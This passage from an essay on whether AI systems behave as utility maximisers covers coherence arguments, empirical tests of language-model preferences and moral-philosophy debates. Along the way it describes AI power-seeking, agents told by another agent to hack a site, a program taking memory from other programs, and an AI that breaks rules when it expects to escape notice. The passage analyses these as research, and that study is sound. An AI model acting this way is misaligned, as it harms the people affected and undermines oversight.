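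The most important premise here is that the system has preferences distinct from its behaviour. If we can identify its preferences only from what it does, Shah's problem applies again, because some utility function always fits. Grace suggests looking for internal mechanisms that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but this already assumes some goal-directedness. Shah accepted that the argument explains how a system with weak goals could come to have strong ones, but he still doubted the step from intelligence to weak goals. We could test Grace's prediction by finding conflicting mechanisms inside a system, letting it revise itself, and checking whether it settles on a compromise such as the price of twelve or on something stranger.

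### Training that grades results

In 2026 Yudkowsky answered Shah in a comment on the original essay. He argued that when developers train an AI by reinforcement learning, they usually grade the later outcomes of its actions. A policy that runs in circles wastes time and energy, so it gets a lower grade and training removes it. If the system valued running in circles for its own sake, training would remove that preference too. Yudkowsky thinks evolution did something similar to animals, which mostly act as if they had ranked desires.

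He also cited the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Levine, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site after another AI agent, not a human, gave it to them. Yudkowsky argues that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to succeed.

Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, give his view of training some mathematical support. They study models that learn to predict the next step in a sequence. A user turns such a model into an agent by asking for the steps that go with reaching a goal. Agents made this way have a structural flaw, which Karwowski and Douglas call incoherence. They prove that retraining the models on their own actions by reinforcement learning reduces the flaw and increases their reward. This kind of incoherence isn't a violation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern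 axioms, so the proof doesn't show that training produces expected utility maximisers.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on training being broad enough to remove preferences that aren't about results. Training only discourages behaviour that lowers the grade. A system that always took the first of two equally good options would get the same grade as one that didn't, so the habit could survive and matter in a new situation where the options weren't equally good. Researchers could test the argument by comparing versions of a system with more and less training of this kind, to see whether the more heavily trained ones waste less in situations unlike any they trained on.

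The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the case for danger rests on two claims. The first, which needs its own argument, is that the AI cares about outcomes. The second is that a highly capable AI that cares about outcomes will seek power. Byrnes considers Yudkowsky's point about training a legitimate reason to believe the first claim, and he strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, and he thinks that matters because it leaves room for safer designs.

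To show that the premise matters, Byrnes imagines a school class playing a stock-market game. The pupils don't care about the play money and only want to make the prices show funny numbers. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody bothered to take. Another commenter objected that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to players with consistent strategies. That is a fair point about markets, but it assumes that some players want the money, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to correct the prices.

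Byrnes and Yudkowsky therefore share many expectations, but disagree about whether consistency or training justifies them. This affects what evidence is relevant. If training is the reason, a change in how developers grade their systems could change what the systems care about. Bales similarly suggests that it is sometimes more useful to ask what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop than to model its decision-making formally.

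### Rules and narrow goals

A utility function can also describe an agent that follows rules. In May 2026 a pseudonymous writer used this to argue that maximising a utility function needn't make an AI dangerous. Suppose one trading program maximises only profit. A second program gets a point for copying each legal trade the first would make, and a point for doing nothing whenever the first would make an illegal one. The second program maximises its utility function perfectly and never breaks the law to make money.

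Suppose a program instead lost a point for every illegal trade that anyone ever made. It might break the law once to prevent two other offences, or try to take control of the stock exchange. Similarly, a robot that twitches because of a random signal is harmless, but a capable planner that wanted as many future twitches as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply. So a rule-following agent's safety comes from scoring only its own present action, not how often it or anyone else will follow the rule later.

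An agent's goals can also be narrow. Chess programs choose only among legal moves and don't try to distract their opponents or seize more computers, yet they play far better than any human. But an agent with narrow options can still cause side effects. Some operating systems close other programs when memory runs out. A game program in training might happen to search in a way that uses up the memory. If the system then closed other programs, the game program would have more memory for the rest of the game and might win more often. Training would reinforce this way of searching, even though the program had never represented anything outside its game.

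Agents of this kind would probably cost more to build. One method is to train an unrestricted agent and then train a second to imitate it except where the first breaks a rule, which might roughly double the cost. Feedback on actions can also be slower than feedback on results. For example, a trading firm knows its profit every day but may wait years for a court to rule on a trade. And if the unrestricted agent is already dangerous, training the second comes too late. A training method called MONA avoids this by rewarding the agent for the current step and for how wise an overseer judges the action to be, but never for later results.

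Decision theory permits both such agents and the dangerous kind, so the argument for such agents relies on developers being willing to pay the extra cost and on the rules lasting as the agents become more capable. Commercial users have a reason to want an agent that stays within limits, but a company racing its competitors may not wait for one. It is harder to judge whether the rules would last. People resent some of their own rules, such as having to ask for permission, and would drop them if they could. They see other rules, such as being kind to a partner, as part of what they want. An AI trained to obey the law might see this rule either way, and its behaviour would look the same until it could gain by breaking the law and expected to get away with it.

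## Whether language models choose as if they had one score

Researchers can check whether the choices of existing AI systems fit a single score. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers don't give these models a score for states of the world, so if their choices fit one, it came from training.

### Fitting a score to forced choices

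Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, introduced a method that later studies have copied and criticised. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" or "B". Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, they usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

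To turn these counts into scores, they used a random utility model, in which an outcome's score varies each time the agent considers it. Each outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the score varies around that average. The agent chooses whichever outcome happens to score higher at the time. If the scores follow independent bell curves, the probability that x beats y is

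P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, x wins with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. If the averages are equal, each outcome wins half the time.

The last step is to test the scores on pairs that weren't used to fit them. The scores get a pair right if the outcome that the language model usually chose has the higher average. They could easily fail this test, because the 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and the fit has only two numbers per outcome to predict them all. An outcome must also keep the same score whatever the alternative is, so the choices can't be fitted by redescribing each outcome according to what it was offered against.

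Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores predicted choices better for larger models. They also sampled triples of outcomes and looked for cycles. An agent that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. The scores of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, or put them after pages of unrelated computer code.

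The fitted scores sometimes imply preferences that developers presumably didn't intend. The researchers had GPT-4o choose between saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated from its choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny favouring any country if asked outright.

Some models answer "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which turns these answers into an even split, and interpret the split as indifference. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Treating such answers as indifference also made the scores fit better across many models.

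However, an agent with no preference between the money and the car could give the same answers, because it can't decline to choose. The small-improvement test could help tell these cases apart. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,500 over the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders, while preferring $3,500 to $3,000, it would resemble the would-be lawyer who prefers a raise but can't rank law against music.

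### What one noisy ranking rules out

Noise can make an agent with a single ranking look inconsistent. If three outcomes have almost equal average scores, a few unlucky answers will form a cycle. A fair test of whether an agent has a single ranking has to allow for noise.

Suppose that A beats B 70 per cent of the time, and B beats C 70 per cent of the time. If every option has one average score and the same amount of noise, A must beat C at least 70 per cent of the time. A larger gap between averages makes a win more likely, and the gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C. With bell-curve noise, A should beat C about 85 per cent of the time. The general condition is strong stochastic transitivity. Whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, it requires that

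P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C).

If A beat C only 60 per cent of the time, the choices would violate this condition, although the majority of answers would still put A first, B second and C third. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which studies judgements about seven moral principles, uses a weaker standard that accepts such choices. Its "weak utility model" requires only that each choice agree with one fixed ranking at least half the time.

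Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models for strong stochastic transitivity. In each of four tasks, the models compared 50 items, two at a time. They judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more inhabitants, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of the condition, and simulated how large a shortfall chance would produce if a single score explained the choices. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. It remained when they analysed each question wording and each order of the options separately, so a habit of choosing the first option can't explain it.

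This result doesn't directly refute the kind of fit Mazeika and colleagues used. Chawla and colleagues assume that the noise is the same for every option, and under that assumption a single score implies strong stochastic transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues instead give each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have averages of 1.5, 1 and 0, and variances of 8.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula above then gives the second row of this table, where A beats C less often than B does.

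| What produces the choices | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, equal noise | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| One score, much noisier for A | 57% | 84% | 69% |
| Three rankings taking turns | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Unequal noise still can't produce a cycle in the majority choices, because the outcome with the higher average score always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example of such a cycle, which neither version of the single score can reproduce. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

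### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model has several consistent rankings and, before each answer, in effect picks one at random and follows it. In the last row of the table, the agent uses the ranking A, B, C 40 per cent of the time, B, C, A 30 per cent of the time, and C, A, B 30 per cent of the time. It therefore chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time, under the first and third rankings, but A over C only 40 per cent of the time, under the first. The company board that votes in a circle has the same structure, with directors in place of rankings. Chawla and colleagues suggest that this could happen because models learn from text by millions of people with conflicting values.

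They fitted such mixtures to the data and calculated an effective number of rankings for each model. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, but if one is used 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, they count as about 1.4.

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

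Human answers to the moral dilemmas gave about 2.6. The most common human ranking, with a weight of 59 per cent, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26 per cent, protected law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the most common human one.

Mixtures usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single score, and the improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. But the number of rankings is less certain than it appears in the table. The mixtures in the prediction test could have at most five rankings, so 4.9 is close to the maximum. The method was also reliable only up to four rankings in tests on artificial data. Gemma 4 31B's moral choices also violated strong stochastic transitivity, although the method found only one ranking behind them, so something else must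 contribute, perhaps noise that differs between options or affects several options together.

A model may also produce more than one ranking because it is confused, not because it has more than one set of values. When ranking 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. There is only one correct order, so this looks like confusion about Denver. Confusion could also explain some inconsistent moral choices.

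### How a good fit can hide cycles

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the 2025 method on seven newer models, using outcomes that covered religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The fitted scores predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and the worst of the 28 fits still predicted 88.9 per cent. Scores can easily predict this many of an agent's choices even when no single ranking can explain all of them.

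Suppose an agent compares 30 outcomes, divided into ten groups of three. It always prefers an outcome from a higher group to one from a lower group, but its preferences within each group form a cycle. Any ranking must contradict at least one of the agent's preferences in each group, so the best ranking matches 425 of the 435 pairs, or 97.7 per cent. Only 10 of the 4,060 triples are cycles, about a quarter of 1 per cent. But every outcome belongs to a cycle, and a trader who offered the agent the three outcomes in any one group could run a money pump.

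The accuracy measure also leaves out how often an outcome wins, which strong stochastic transitivity depends on. If A beats C 60 per cent of the time and the scores predict 85 per cent, the prediction still counts as correct.

Accuracy therefore depends on how many comparisons are easy. In three of Zhou and Ackerman's four sets, each outcome combined a group with a number of lives saved, such as 1,000 people from a particular country or 60 giant pandas. A model that usually prefers saving more lives will make many of these choices predictably. The scores were slightly less accurate (92.1 per cent) on the policies, which had no such numbers.

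A score can therefore summarise most of an agent's choices even if the agent's preferences aren't transitive. The summary will be reliable for choices between outcomes ranked far apart, but may be useless for those ranked close together.

### Putting a price on preferences

A ranking only has to put options in the right order, but when options are valued in money, the differences between the amounts must also add up. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of a user's tastes and asked them to value flights, apartments and hotel rooms on the user's behalf.

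Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $300 for flight X and $450 for flight Y, and the flights cost $200 and $300. The user would gain $100 from buying X and $150 from buying Y. If we show the model both offers and ask how much the price of Y could rise before the user was indifferent between them, it should answer $50. If it answers $20, no set of dollar values for the two flights fits all three answers. If it answers −$20, its answer also implies that X is the better deal, while its first two estimates imply that Y is.

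Ford and colleagues put 300 such questions to each model 15 times and averaged the answers. For each of nine combinations of market and user, they then looked for the dollar values that came closest to reproducing the averages. For five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no set of values fitted in any of the nine cases. For Qwen 3.6 27B, none fitted in four of the nine. The best values missed by 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels.

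Most of the inconsistency came from the difference between valuing one item and comparing two offers. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance could explain in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons. In 2 to 12.5 per cent, they produced clear preferences for opposite offers, so a shopping program's purchase could depend on whether its designer had asked it to value each item or compare the two. Comparing two offers by way of a third caused fewer contradictions for most models.

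The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whatever she buys. That doesn't hold for users with tight budgets, whose willingness to pay could be sensible and still fail the test. A model could also rank every offer consistently but get the amounts wrong. The answers are estimates of somebody else's preferences, so they are weak evidence of what the model itself would choose. Ford and colleagues didn't put the questions to people, who also give different valuations when the question changes.

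People often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, a well-known inconsistency. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, which gave lower prices for selling an object than for buying it. Someone who traded at those prices would lose money every time they bought an object and resold it.

### Lotteries and risk

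The axioms of expected utility also cover gambles, which none of the results so far have tested. The gaps between the fitted scores come from how often a model chooses one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the gaps between utilities from the gambles an agent will accept. The two methods needn't agree on the relative sizes of the gaps.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' scores follow expected utility by including lotteries among the options. If receiving $100 has a fitted score of 1 and receiving nothing has a score of −1, a coin flip between them should have a score of 0. The average gap between the fitted and expected scores was smaller for larger models. The same was true of gambles with unstated probabilities. For example, the score for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average of the scores for individual candidates,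 weighted by their chances. This is evidence that larger models come closer to expected utility, though they may still depart from it.

Tak and colleagues tested the four axioms separately. For completeness, they swapped the order of two options and checked whether the answer stayed the same. For transitivity, they looked for cycles of preference among three options. For continuity, they offered a sure $20 against a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched from the sure money to the gamble only once. For independence, they mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked whether the preference reversed. Models that reasoned in writing before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately.

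However, the prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so a model could pass by calculating expected values correctly, whatever it preferred. These two tests are therefore weak evidence about a model's own preferences.

Tak and colleagues left this instruction out of other experiments, and Qwen3-4B still switched from sure money to gambles almost exactly where the gamble's average payout became larger than the sure amount. But when the prompt told it to act mildly afraid, it never gambled. One could say that the prompt gave it a new utility function, or that it was still trying to do what the user wanted. Either way, the scores from the original experiment would not predict its choices once the instruction to act afraid was added.

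Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found aversion to risk in all twelve models they studied. The models chose between investment portfolios and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much the return varies, both in per cent. Buchanan and Foster fitted the score

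V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. This is an expected utility, because μ is the average return and σ² + μ² is the average of the squared return. The estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30.

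| | Safer portfolio | Riskier portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.0031 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| β = 0.0114 | 4.4 | −1.4 |

By these estimates, Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. Every model also chose portfolios with higher returns and lower risk over those that were worse on both counts. Transitivity held in 86 to 100 per cent of the triples that tested it. The experiment didn't test the independence axiom, so its results can't show whether a rule such as risk-weighted expected utility would describe the models as well or better.

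Both studies tested Qwen models, which were risk-averse in the study where they answered at once and nearly risk-neutral in the one where they reasoned first. The studies also used different tasks and model sizes, so reasoning may not be the cause. If it is, a model's attitude to risk depends on how long it reasons before answering.

When choices between gambles contradict each other, it can also be hard to tell which axiom they violate. According to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the Allais choices by dropping the assumption that any two options can be compared, without giving up independence. A language model that made those choices might therefore have incomplete preferences.

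### The numbers inside the model

Before producing each piece of text, a language model gives every possible next piece a number called a logit, and a larger logit makes that piece more likely. Buchanan and Foster show that this procedure is mathematically the same as a random utility model in which the logits are the average scores. In this sense, every language model calculates a score for each option and tends to choose the one with the highest score.

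But the logit belongs to the letter "A" or "B" in a particular prompt. It can be a score for the portfolio that the letter stands for only if it stays the same relative to the alternatives when irrelevant details change. Buchanan and Foster tested this by offering two identical portfolios. Nine of the twelve models gave the same letter almost every time, which does no harm when the portfolios are identical.

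They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This should leave the odds between the original two unchanged, a condition that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. (It is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.) On their index, 1 means that the odds stay the same and 0.5 means that they triple or fall to a third. The models' averages ranged from 0.92 down to 0.12. The order of preference was fairly stable, but its strength depended on whether the worst portfolio was offered.

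Mazeika and colleagues looked for scores inside the models. They trained a simple formula to predict an outcome's fitted score from the model's internal activity as it processed the description. In larger models, the predicted scores accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted scores did, so the internal activity contains information about the ranking. But a model trained on a lot of text about what people want could represent how desirable an outcome is without using that information to choose. Researchers could get stronger evidence by altering this representation and checking whether the choices change to match.

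The same researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted score more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that scores fitted to forced choices can also predict free answers, though each answer is still a statement about which option is best.

### Offering models what they prefer

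A model that pursues the outcomes it ranks highly should work harder to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking models to write essays, summarise grant proposals, report on technical incidents, and translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor had promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models, which were not told the promised outcomes, then judged which text was better.

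Excluding ties, the texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the 8,400 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Other changes to the prompt did affect the quality of the writing.

| Difference between the prompts | Share won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
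| Urging the model to do well or not | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

A maximiser might try equally hard in both versions. In three of the four sets of outcomes, even the lowest-ranked outcome saves lives, and a model that loses nothing by making an effort has every reason to do its best for any good outcome. But if the models were doing this, urging them should not have improved their writing when a good outcome was already at stake. It did improve their writing in a comparison where both prompts promised money for a children's hospital. The promise of saving 1,000 lives also produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

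The models may not have believed in the sponsor. They didn't ignore the promises altogether, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so this may be a learned response to certain topics rather than a comparison of outcomes. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost.

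These results count against the idea that the models compute the fitted score and pursue it in everything they do. They are compatible with a score that fits forced choices well, since both findings came from the same seven models. GPT-4o's apparent preference for Japanese lives over American ones might therefore never affect how it translates a document, but it could matter if someone asked it where to send aid. Zhou and Ackerman cite similar findings from experiments by Slama and colleagues, in which the models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed other tasks.

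## What a score leaves out about values

A score can predict an agent's choices without explaining them. GPT-4o's fitted scores imply a rate of exchange between American and Japanese lives, but they don't show what, if anything, the model counts as a reason for that rate. Critics of utility functions have long raised the same objection about people, usually along with two others. One is that a score puts unlike values, such as loyalty and comfort, on one scale. The other is that, because the form fits any set of values, it makes a nurse and a torturer look like the same kind of agent with different numbers.

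### Three gifts of $100

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each give $100 to a flood relief fund at a public dinner. Ana wants the flood victims to eat. Ben wants the other guests to admire him. Cara promised the fund $100 and thinks she ought to keep her word. If the outcomes are just the amounts given, a score that peaks at $100 fits all three donors and doesn't distinguish their motives.

Describing the outcomes in more detail does distinguish the donors. Suppose each donor values keeping the $100 at 1. Suppose also that Ana assigns 2 to the victims getting food they would otherwise lack, Ben assigns 2 to people seeing him give, and Cara assigns 2 to keeping her promise. These scores predict different choices once the circumstances change.

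| Situation | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public gift, fund short of money | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| Secret gift, fund short of money | Gives | Keeps | Gives |
| Public gift, fund has all it can spend | Keeps | Gives | Gives |

An observer couldn't tell the donors apart from the dinner alone, but could by also seeing what they did when nobody else was watching and when the fund was full. Finer differences need more inventive tests. A fourth donor, Dan, might keep his promises only because breaking them makes him feel guilty. He matches Cara in every row of the table, but if someone offered him a pill that removed guilt, he would take it and keep the money. So the complaint about motives is partly a complaint about badly chosen outcomes.

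However, the explanation is in the descriptions of the outcomes, not in the numbers, which are 1 and 2 for every donor. We separated the donors by writing "victims fed", "seen giving" and "promise kept" into the outcomes, and we couldn't use the axioms to choose those phrases. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) proposes making this step explicit. It represents a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in a given context, and which sets of properties outweigh which others.

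One of their examples resembles Sen's case of a guest who leaves the last apple out of politeness. A guest may take any piece of cake except the biggest, so taking the medium piece is rude only when there is no bigger one. We could treat each piece on each menu as a separate outcome, but ten pieces of different sizes make 1,013 menus of two or more pieces, which gives 5,110 outcomes to score. The single property "biggest piece on offer" replaces all of these outcomes and explains why taking the medium piece is sometimes rude.

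### Rewriting a moral theory as a ranking

Moral philosophers have argued about a larger version of this problem, in which whole theories give the same verdicts for different reasons. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Its best-known version, utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by total happiness, so it permits killing an innocent person if that would produce slightly more happiness overall. Many other theories forbid this. To "consequentialize" such a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes for which choosing the best available outcome always gives the theory's verdicts.

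Dreier's 1993 method is to count whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise makes an outcome worse. The philosopher Marius Baumann explains in *Going Algorithmic* that this relies on a broad notion of consequence. Someone who practises her badminton serve gets fitter as an effect, but she may also value a life that has the practice itself as a part. In this broad sense, one consequence of telling a lie is that you have told a lie.

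This first step isn't enough to capture how most people think about promises. Suppose Abe could break one promise to stop five other people, including Bert, from breaking one each. Many moral theories require Abe to keep his promise. But if every broken promise scores −1, keeping it scores −5 and breaking it scores −1. We could score Abe's broken promises at −10 instead, but if everyone used that ranking, Bert would have to break a promise whenever doing so would stop Abe from breaking one. Each person therefore needs their own "agent-relative" ranking, in which their own broken promises score −10 and other people's score −1.

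| Outcome | Every breach costs 1 | Abe's ranking | Bert's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe keeps his promise, the five others break theirs | −5 | −5 | −14 |
| Abe breaks his promise, the five others keep theirs | −1 | −10 | −1 |

Abe's ranking now puts keeping his promise above breaking it. He could still break one promise to prevent eleven breaches by others, so an absolute ban on breaking promises would require giving a breach infinite disutility or giving promise-keeping strict priority over other aims. Many moral theories also forbid breaking one promise today to stop yourself breaking several next year, so the ranking has to depend on the time as well as the person.

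Philosophers want such rankings for different reasons. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that any plausible theory can be rewritten this way. He finds consequentialism compelling in one respect, despite utilitarianism's verdicts, because it seems odd to forbid someone from bringing about the outcome he ought to prefer. A rewritten theory keeps this idea and avoids those verdicts, as long as its ranking is believable in its own right. Portmore defends Abe's ranking by arguing that people have a special responsibility for their own acts, so Abe should blame himself more for breaking his word than for letting others break theirs. If a theory's verdicts would require an unbelievable ranking, Portmore is willing to give up some of the verdicts.

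Dreier goes further. He thinks the original theory and the rewritten one are the same theory in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, the philosopher Andrew Schroeder points out that Dreier and Portmore can't both be right, because if the two versions are the same theory, the rewritten one can't be more attractive than the original.

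A third group rewrites theories as rankings only for convenience. The philosopher Seth Lazar wanted to know what a theory of duties implies when people are unsure of the facts. He needed a ranking to average before he could use decision theory, but he didn't need to believe that the ranking explained the duties.

### Theories that no ranking fits

The recipe resembles the function that gives a robot one point for each twitch, since both start from the behaviour to be explained and work back to the score. Brown (2011) proves in *Consequentialize This* that rewriting still fails for several familiar theories if "maximise the good" requires a single ranking for everyone.

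Brown represents a theory by the options it permits. For each agent i and each finite set A of possible worlds that the agent might choose between, R_i(A) is the set of worlds that it would be right to choose. The theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds always puts the right choices, and only those, at the top. Brown proves that this happens if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

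- *Agent neutrality*: R_i(A) = R_j(A) for any two agents i and j.
- *No moral dilemmas*: R_i(A) is never empty.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every other choice that includes x.

We can get a ranking from these conditions by ranking y at least as high as x whenever y is right in a choice between just those two. The ranking is complete because there are no dilemmas. It is also transitive. Suppose instead that y ranks at least as high as x, and z at least as high as y, but z ranks below x. Then x is right and z is wrong in a choice between x and z, so by dominance z is also wrong when all three are available. If y were right in that three-way choice, z would have to be wrong in a choice between y and z, but it isn't. So y is wrong too, and by the same reasoning so is x. Then none of the three is right, which contradicts the second condition.

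A theory with absolute prohibitions can break the second condition, because someone may face a choice in which every option violates a right. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests allowing the ranking to be circular, so that every option is worse than some other and all are wrong. No set of numbers could represent such a ranking.

Theories that require only a good enough result violate dominance. An example would be a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being that the best available act would.

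| Well-being on offer | Minimum required | Is 100 right? | Is 80 right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 100 and 80 | 96 | Yes | No |
| 100, 80 and 60 | 80 | Yes | Yes |

A ranking would have to place 100 above 80 to fit the first choice, and place them equal to fit the second. So no fixed ranking of outcomes reproduces this theory's list of permitted acts, though the behaviour of someone who follows the theory still fits some function over histories.

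Abe's refusal violates agent neutrality, because the same two worlds call for different choices from different people. The obvious response is to rank pairs of a world and an agent, such as "this world, for Abe". Brown replies that far too many rankings would then fit. Abe only compares pairs that include him, so we could move all of his pairs above or below all of Bert's without changing anybody's duties. No single ranking would deserve to be called the good. This defeats the hope of showing that all moral agents pursue the same thing. It doesn't undermine the claim that each agent has a utility function, because utility functions don't imply comparisons between agents.

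The proof also requires that any agent could face any set of worlds, including worlds in which she never existed. Brown admits that this is unrealistic. If only realistic choices count, perhaps Abe could never bring about a world that Bert could also bring about, and agent neutrality would never fail. The fruit-swapper case was similar, because labelling each fruit with its alternative ensured that no outcome appeared in two comparisons. Dietrich and List likewise find that redescribing the options has limits unless we allow unilluminating redescriptions.

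Brown, who finds moral dilemmas implausible, thinks these limits help consequentialists, because if every rival theory could be restated as a form of consequentialism, consequentialism would amount to the claim that right acts are right.

### Same verdicts, different theories

Even where an ethical theory can be rewritten as maximisation, this doesn't prove that its followers were maximisers all along. Baumann shows that rewriting also works in the other direction. Someone could turn utilitarianism into a list of commands, one for each possible situation, each telling the agent to do whatever happens to maximise happiness. Or, as Portmore suggests, she could present it as a version of Kant's ethics, by insisting that we treat people as ends in themselves exactly when we give their interests equal weight in maximising happiness. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham would then count as a Kantian,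 by the same reasoning that would make Kant a maximiser.

Dreier accepts this and infers that the labels don't matter. It is at least as reasonable to infer the opposite, that a theory's verdicts don't determine the theory. Dietrich and List compare the situation to rival scientific theories that predict the same observations. People who regard theories as tools for prediction think the choice between them matters little, while those who regard theories as descriptions of reality think at most one is true.

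Theories with the same verdicts can also differ in practice when their supporters change their minds about something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a religious utilitarian who believes that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills the greatest happiness. He agrees with a secular utilitarian about every act. But if he became convinced that God willed cruelty, he would have to approve of cruelty, and the secular utilitarian wouldn't. Their reasons therefore contain information that their current rankings don't.

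The rewritten theory can also give the wrong reason why an act is forbidden. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The philosopher Christopher Howard objects that a rewritten theory forbids the killing because you ought to prefer an outcome in which you yourself have not killed anyone, when the real reason is what you owe the sixth person. Portmore can reply that you ought to prefer not to kill him out of respect for him. This makes the preference look less self-centred, but Portmore would also be conceding that the most basic part of the explanation comes before the ranking of outcomes.

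Schroeder describes a different loss, which occurs when a theory combines two kinds of consideration. Under many theories, we should do good within limits set by other people's rights. A doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes may bring about a better outcome than any permitted act and still act wrongly. A single ranking can place this act no higher than just below the worst permitted one, which is also where we would put giving slightly too little to charity. The ranking correctly places both acts among the wrong ones, but it doesn't show that one did a lot of good by forbidden means while the other did slightly too little good. Two separate lists, one for benefits and one for violations, would preserve the difference.

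According to Schroeder, the form of a measure also affects how people use it. Health economists often compare medical programmes by how many disability-adjusted life years they save, a measure that combines early death with time spent in poor health. In its simplest version, a year saved for someone who is otherwise well counts as much as a year saved for the sickest patient. Economists know how to add weights to change this. In a major article on the measure, Christopher Murray cited plenty of evidence that people care how health is distributed. But he proposed to adjust the measure only where there was a consensus, and he left distribution out because people disagreed about how it matters. The mathematics allowed either choice, but leaving distribution out was the default, so only including it needed an argument. This is evidence about the habits of people who use such measures, and Schroeder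 grants that the measures' benefits may outweigh this drawback.

### What a bare preference drops

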